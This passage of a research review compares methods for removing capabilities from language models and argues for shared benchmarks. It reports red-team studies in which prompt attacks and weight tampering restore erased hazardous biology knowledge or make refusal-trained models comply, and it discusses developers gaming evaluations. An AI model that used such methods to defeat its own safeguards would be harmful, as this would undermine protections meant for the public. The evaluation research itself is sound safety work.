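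Safety and ethics researchers also accept different evidence. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from their titles and abstracts. They found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Norms seem to differ within safety research too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers. All four papers on robustness or on deliberately attacking models reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the four on reinforcement learning from human feedback or the two on interpretability did. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny, with only one paper on robustness, and Navaie coded all the papers alone,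 so the consistency of the coding is not yet known. A study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

### What separation costs

The most obvious problem caused by this separation is missing baselines. If an unlearning paper compares its method only with other unlearning methods, readers can't tell whether an existing editing method would have done better. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that it sometimes would, at least for facts learned in pretraining.

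Separate testing can also miss failures that appear only when developers combine methods. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs, for example by setting some of its weights to zero. When they compressed a model this way after editing it by fine-tuning, the edits deteriorated much faster than when they compressed it first. A developer who edits a model and then compresses it to run on phones could therefore lose the edit, even if each method had passed its own community's tests.

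Other failures are common to several methods but look like quirks of each. *Why Steering Works* shows how close some of the methods are. Suppose part of a layer turns incoming activations $h_i$ into $Wh_i + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a list of fixed numbers added at the end. Changing the model gives

$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2\Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning can change both $W$ and $b$, while adding a fixed steering vector is the same as changing $b$ alone. If the layer normally outputs (4, 2) and the steering vector is (−3, 0), the result is (1, 2), the same as if 3 had been subtracted from the first number in $b$. The multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of the change.

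In experiments on two models, both kinds of change had similar effects as their strength increased. The models' preference for the target concept rose steadily and then levelled off, while their ability to write a coherent, relevant answer declined. A community that studied only steering might attribute this trade-off to steering.

Researchers may also repeat one another's mistakes. Gonen and Goldberg warned that one measure can miss hidden bias, but five years later RMU's developers still took the failure of linear classifiers as evidence that their method did more than hide knowledge. The same may have happened with side effects. *RASteer* (2026) points out that earlier methods for steering image models away from a concept ignored which concepts to keep, so they also suppressed concepts that shared directions with the target. Unlearning researchers had been using retain sets to protect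 other knowledge for years. But some image-erasure methods that edit weights also had such protection, so isolation between communities can't be the whole explanation.

### What separation is good for

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, writing about safety and ethics, warn that separate fields reinvent each other's ideas. But they also argue that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis might weaken.

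Research on removal offers some support for this. Gonen and Goldberg, Patil and colleagues, and Deeb and Roger each found that information had survived an attempt to remove it. They used different tests, models and removal methods, so a flaw in any one test couldn't explain all three results. The separation between communities may also explain the variety of methods. SISA came from people who wanted exact deletion, and the proof behind LEACE came from people who wanted to guarantee that a classifier would fail. A single community with a single goal might not have produced both.

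Independent work is only a check if somebody compares the results, though, and the separation does the most harm by hindering that comparison. A researcher can invent a good method without reading about competing methods, but can't show it is the best available without testing it against them.

### People and papers that cross over

A few researchers have worked in several of these communities. David Bau and Belinkov co-wrote the paper that introduced MEMIT, as well as a 2024 paper on editing concepts in image models with Gandikota. Gandikota and Bau then applied the idea behind ESD to language models in ELM. Eric Mitchell, who wrote early papers on model editing, also co-wrote the paper that introduced direct preference optimization. Kyle O'Brien worked on both the study of the 417 combinations and the experiments on filtering training data.

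Besides Li and colleagues' work, some papers connect the fields directly. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests editing as a removal method. Luo and colleagues put editing and unlearning into one framework because they found existing evaluations too isolated. Triantafillou and colleagues compare their broader notion of unlearning with editing because both must generalise beyond the examples a developer supplies, but they leave a formal treatment of editing to future work.

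Workshops are also bringing people together. Computer vision conferences have scheduled a joint workshop on unlearning and model editing in 2024 (ECCV), 2025 (ICCV) and 2026 (ECCV). Bau spoke at the first on "Three Perspectives on Unlearning". The organisers and speakers of ICML's *Workshop on Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* (2025) included a legal scholar and came from the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities. Its call for papers covered editing as well as unlearning but did not list refusal training. The workshop's description mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback only as an approach that suppresses unwanted output without removing the underlying knowledge.

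## Would shared benchmarks improve conclusions about capability removal?

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closest to a trial of shared testing in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and then attacked all the results in the same 11 ways. The methods came from several communities: gradient difference from unlearning, ELM from concept erasure, and RMU and circuit breakers from representation engineering. Another, TAR, trains a model to withstand simulated attacks on its weights.

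The researchers saved each method's model at eight points during training and added one published TAR model, for a total of 65. They also attacked nine models from work on refusal: the original Llama, seven versions trained further to resist harmful requests, and one trained to comply with everything. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six were model tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations.

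### Eight methods, one set of attacks

Before the attacks, Che and colleagues gave each unlearned model a score that combines what it lost on purpose with what it lost by accident:

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W_1) - (U_0 - U_1)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

Here $W$ is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 0.25, and $U$ is general usefulness. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after unlearning. $U$ is a weighted average of scores on two exams, MMLU and AGIEval, at a quarter each, and on MT-Bench, a test of written answers, at half. A score of 1 means the model only guesses about biology and is otherwise as useful as before.

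For the original Llama, usefulness is 0.64/4 + 0.41/4 + 0.78/2 = 0.65. Circuit breakers lowered usefulness by 0.01 and biology accuracy by 0.44, from 0.70 to 0.26, so their score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96. TAR lowered biology accuracy by 0.42, to 0.28, but it also lowered usefulness by 0.38, so its score is (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45 = 0.09.

The table shows the highest-scoring version from each method. The two middle columns give biology accuracy after whichever attack of that kind worked best.

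| Method | Biology accuracy | After prompt attack | After tampering | Score before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
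| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Scores before the attacks poorly predicted which methods' removal would last. Circuit breakers and ELM ranked first and second before the attacks, but after tampering they had the third-highest and highest biology accuracy of the eight methods. Further training was the most effective attack. Even the smallest amount tested, on harmless biology text, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

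Only TAR withstood the attacks, but it badly damaged the model. The MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and the model's output was often not fluent. TAR would have ranked first in a test of resistance alone but last in a test of removal and usefulness. Che and colleagues chose which version of each method to report by its score before the attacks, which ignores resistance, so the 65 models may include better compromises.

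No single community's usual tests would have produced this table. An unlearning paper would typically have compared RMU with gradient difference, and a paper on refusals would have counted harmful replies. Neither would have shown that a method from concept erasure and one from representation engineering look equally good at first and then fail in the same way. Tampering also worked on all nine refusal models, which again included circuit breakers.

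### How much one attack reveals about another

Testing every model against every attack takes a lot of resources, and fewer tests may be enough if the attacks overlap. Che and colleagues measured how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's biology accuracy, then looked for a few underlying factors that would account for the pattern. Three factors explained 89% of the variation among the unlearned models. They explained 96% among the nine refusal models, but a few factors will always explain much of the variation among so few models.

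Correlations between the success rates of the five prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so a sixth would probably add little information. The tampering attacks were more varied.

Tampering was also useful for judging models whose weights stay private. For 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of further training recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed an attack that it kept secret from the defence researchers, and further training did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. An evaluator can therefore use tampering as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, but not as an upper limit, because the secret attack did better on five models.

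The results carried over less well to a separate biology test from the institute, where scores were only weakly related to tampering success measured on WMDP. A shared benchmark built on one exam could therefore rank methods correctly for that exam and still be a poor guide to the wider subject.

Che and colleagues' study has other limits. It tested only versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 model. RMU held up best of the methods that left the model usable, but in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* it was the easiest method to reverse on Zephyr 7B. The study measured exam accuracy for the unlearning models and compliance with harmful requests for the refusal models, so it can't show which approach is safer. It also included no standard model-editing method and no model that had never learned the biology.

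### A common test for tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presented at the KDD conference in August, tested more models, but only for refusal. The benchmark was developed because earlier papers on defences against tampering lacked a shared standard for safety or usefulness, as a comparison of how four well-known defences had been evaluated showed. An earlier review cited in the paper found that papers often reported resistance to thousands of steps of further training, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood only several hundred.

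The study ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, tuning each attack separately for each model. It mainly measured harmful replies with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because an attack can make a model more compliant while also damaging its general capabilities. Without this condition, one attack left Qwen3 8B answering harmful requests but cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

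At least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 for every model, including the five with special defences. In early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones. TAR again showed some resistance, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it again greatly reduced the model's general ability. Even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended Llama.

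Eight of the 27 points in that drop came from TAR's failure to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Reading the 18% as a pure measure of knowledge would therefore overestimate the damage.

Developers rarely publish such results themselves. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most of the leading open-weight models include no tampering tests.

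### Testing the metrics

A shared benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the metrics themselves in *OpenUnlearning*. Their software combines TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, three benchmarks that had been hard to compare. For example, researchers had used different versions of negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU and MUSE.

One test of 12 metrics used 30 small models trained on facts about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark and 30 trained on similar text without those facts. A good metric should give higher scores to the models trained on the facts. Each metric's AUROC measures how reliably it does this, with 0.5 being chance.

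Next, they took models that a metric had judged to be successfully unlearned, trained them on the forgotten facts again, and did the same with the retrained reference. For each metric, they calculated

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the reference's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\ 1\right)$$

If the reference's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, *R* is 0.5. The unlearned model picked up the facts twice as fast as a model that never had them, so it should not have passed the metric.

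The truth ratio, which TOFU uses, was the best at detecting knowledge, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its *R* on the relearning test was only 0.43. Word overlap with the correct answer, a very common measure, did worse on detection (0.79) and little better on relearning (0.48). Extraction strength, which measures how little of a text the model needs to see before it can complete the rest, was the best overall, with 0.92 on detection and 0.68 on relearning. None of the 12 measures did well on both tests, even though the conditions were favourable. The model had only a billion weights and had learned the facts in fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to undo than pretraining.

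Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of three scores, which is low if any one of them is low. The forgetting score is higher when the model reveals less, the privacy score is higher when membership inference gives results closer to the reference's, and the usefulness score covers everything the model should keep. The last column shows what a plain average would give.

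| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

Gradient difference ranks last of the eight methods by harmonic mean but second by plain average, and the researchers warn that different ways of ranking can produce very different orders. The forgetting scores are a bigger problem for a leaderboard. The retrained reference, which is the goal of data deletion, scores 0.31, lower than six of the eight methods, so ranking by the most forgetting would favor models that go past that goal.

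Some newer metrics build the reference into the score. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures how far a model has moved from its original behaviour towards the reference's:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{reference}} - m_{\text{original}}|}$$

where $m$ is any measure of forgetting. If the original model scores 0.9, the reference 0.4 and the unlearned model 0.5, progress is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But the method caps progress at 1, so an unlearned model that scored 0.1 would also get full marks, although it is further from the reference than the first one. The paper reports a separate privacy measure that does detect such overshooting. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), published in October, extends the relearning comparison to models that process images as well as text, and gives the unlearned model and the reference the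 same amount of retraining.

All these metrics need a reference. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched its reference's outputs but still relearned Korean much faster than the reference did. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) is therefore a little too optimistic in calling evaluation "trivial" when an exactly retrained model exists because a tester can compare outputs.

### When simple methods won

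Representation engineering got its own shared benchmark in early 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The other was to make the model work the concept into its answers, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to an unrelated request. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for relevance and for fluency, and the steering score was the harmonic mean of the three.

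| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best. Sparse autoencoders, which had attracted much interest as a way to find and control concepts, did worse at both tasks than the difference between two averages. Researchers who compared autoencoders only with one another would not have learned this. Only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed themselves, performed nearly as well as fine-tuning.

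The two columns also show why a single score would be misleading. A linear classifier's direction was almost the best for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering a model towards it, so someone who wants to monitor a model and someone who wants to change it should choose different methods.

A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that AxBench had been unfair to autoencoders. The benchmark relied on automatically generated feature descriptions, many of which were poor. When they instead used the topics people assign to Stack Exchange posts as labels, autoencoders came close to the fine-tuning baseline but remained behind prompting. They also found that the AI judge gave some answers no points for the concept even though they clearly contained it.

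This is only a partial rebuttal, because Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts may have been easier. They kept the features that best matched a label, and prompting also did better on their labels. But AxBench's published data and scoring let them find the weakness and measure its effect.

AxBench is at best indirect evidence about capability removal. It tests whether a method can add a concept to a model's answers, and a method that does this well may be bad at keeping a concept out. Asking a model to mention a bridge also raises no security problem, but asking it to keep a secret does, because anyone who controls the prompt can delete the instruction.

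### Four premises

These studies make it possible to state the argument for sharing more exactly. Suppose that:

1. To show that one method removes a capability better than another, researchers must test both on the same models, with the same attacks and the same measures.
2. Researchers rarely do this while each community chooses its own tests.
3. A shared benchmark would make it routine.
4. The benchmark's scores would reflect whether the capability is gone.

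If all four claims are true, shared benchmarks would improve conclusions about removal. The first is hard to dispute because results depend so much on the attack. The mismatched tests of tampering defences and the missing baselines in unlearning papers support the second. The third is plausible, since the TOFU and MUSE maintainers now direct researchers to OpenUnlearning. The main objections concern the fourth.

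### Different goals

One objection to shared benchmarks is that the communities have different goals, so an average of their scores would have no clear meaning. Researchers can also change what a benchmark measures without changing its name. For example, according to *Position*, several papers that used TOFU left out the retrained reference and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

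This objection is decisive against a single score, as the reference's own 0.31 for forgetting shows, but weaker against sharing models and attacks. Che and colleagues applied the same attacks to unlearned models and refusal models without treating exam accuracy and compliance as the same quantity. *GONE* (2026) similarly tests editing and unlearning methods on the same network of linked facts, to see whether a model can still infer a deleted fact. The comparison is fair because the methods have the same target.

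### Tuning to the test

Developers can also tune their defences to a public benchmark. Hossain and colleagues adjusted a defence called Booster to resist a deliberately weak form of further training. On Qwen3 8B, this lowered the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which would have counted as excellent progress on a leaderboard based on that attack. Against the full-strength version, however, none of the defences they adjusted in this way brought the score below 0.82.

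Separate tests don't prevent this, because each community can tune its methods to its own measure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that the current lack of common tampering tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Keeping some attacks secret from developers is a better remedy. Machine learning researchers normally keep test data separate from training data, and the UK AI Security Institute's secret attack applied the same idea to security. A benchmark could publish most of its attacks and have an independent body keep a few secret, though that body would have to replace them as developers learned about them.

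### What a multiple-choice score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the thing the test is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common for ideas like harmlessness. In 39.3% of the benchmarks, at least some of the questions were there because they were easy to obtain. Multiple choice was the only format in 18.5%, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. (When two experts reviewed the same paper they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are approximate.)

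Tests of capability removal have the same weaknesses. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that most used multiple-choice questions and few used open-ended ones. O'Brien and colleagues showed that part of a WMDP score reflects test-taking skill. Small differences between scores may also be noise. If Che and colleagues used nearly all of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the order of the four methods that ended between 64% and 66% means very little.

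Even the target may be wrong. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people checked a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions from WMDP and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, started with an accuracy of 58%. If a method reduced it to guessing on the 108 dangerous questions and left it at 58% on the harmless ones, its accuracy would be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

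If the model knew all 20 harmless answers, its accuracy would be 37%. A leaderboard that puts the lowest accuracy first would therefore rank a method that also removes harmless knowledge above one that removes exactly what it should.

When many groups use the same benchmark, more people look for its faults, and one correction helps everyone. But an undetected fault misleads every group in the same direction, which is less likely with independent tests. A shared benchmark should therefore supplement the tests communities already use and leave room for new ones.

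### One leaderboard or several scores

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe what it takes to get from a score to a conclusion. They write the step as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M$ is the measurement, $A$ the set of assumptions and $I$ the inference. Suppose $M$ is that a model answers 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and $I$ is that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Then $A$ has to include at least that the questions cover the knowledge an attacker would need, that the model would have answered correctly if it could, and that nobody can restore the knowledge. Che and colleagues' experiments refute the last assumption for most of their models. When an assumption fails, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the inference. For circuit breakers, it might become that the model reveals little on this exam to someone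 who can only write prompts.

A leaderboard leaves these assumptions out and encourages readers to combine results that don't fit together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two well-supported findings need not support the conclusion that seems to follow from both. One study might show that a method removes virology knowledge from a small model, and another that a large model's refusals withstand clever prompts. Together they wouldn't show that publishing the weights of a large model with both treatments is safe, because neither study tested that model or gave an attacker its weights.

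Reynolds also warns that averages can hide differences that matter later. Two models might each answer half of a 100-question biology exam correctly, one because it has lost half of every topic and the other because it has lost all of virology and nothing else. They would tie on a leaderboard, but a developer worried about viruses should prefer the second.

The alternative is to share the models and attacks and report a separate result for each goal:

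| Stated goal | What to measure | What to compare it with | Attacks that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | Answers and membership inference | The retrained reference | Equal retraining of both models |
| Capability removal | Dangerous knowledge, in open-ended answers as well as multiple choice | A model trained on filtered data | Prompts, changed activations, further training |
| Model editing | The new answer, its consequences and neighbouring facts | The answers the developer specified | Extraction of the old answer, if the aim was to delete it |
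| Making a concept unreadable | What classifiers can recover | The best guess without the representation | Non-linear classifiers and new data |
| Refusal | Harmful replies and needless refusals | The developer's policy | Prompts, and also tampering if the weights are public |

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) already separates two of these results, with one test for compliance with dangerous requests and another for dangerous knowledge. The knowledge test scores whichever of the four answers the model gives the highest probability, so a refusal isn't counted as a lack of knowledge.

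Separate scores are harder to read than a ranking, and developers can advertise only their best one. A benchmark could limit this selective reporting by requiring researchers to state their goal and threat model before testing and to publish all their results.

Many parts of a shared benchmark already exist. Che and colleagues released 64 of their models and Dorna and colleagues more than 450, while Hossain and colleagues published software for running the attacks. The most important gap is reference models. Those for invented authors take little compute to train, but for hazardous knowledge someone has to train a model from scratch on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for a model with 6.9 billion weights. Such a model can be compared fairly only with a treated model that has the same design and otherwise the same training, so a common set would probably have to start from models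 of about that size, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

Running every attack on every model would also take too much compute. Since three factors explain most of the variation, a few attacks of different kinds may be enough. In Che and colleagues' data, the sets of three attacks that best predicted a model's worst result under prompt attacks all included at least one kind of tampering. But those data come from a single model family, so researchers would first have to check that the same few attacks are enough for others.
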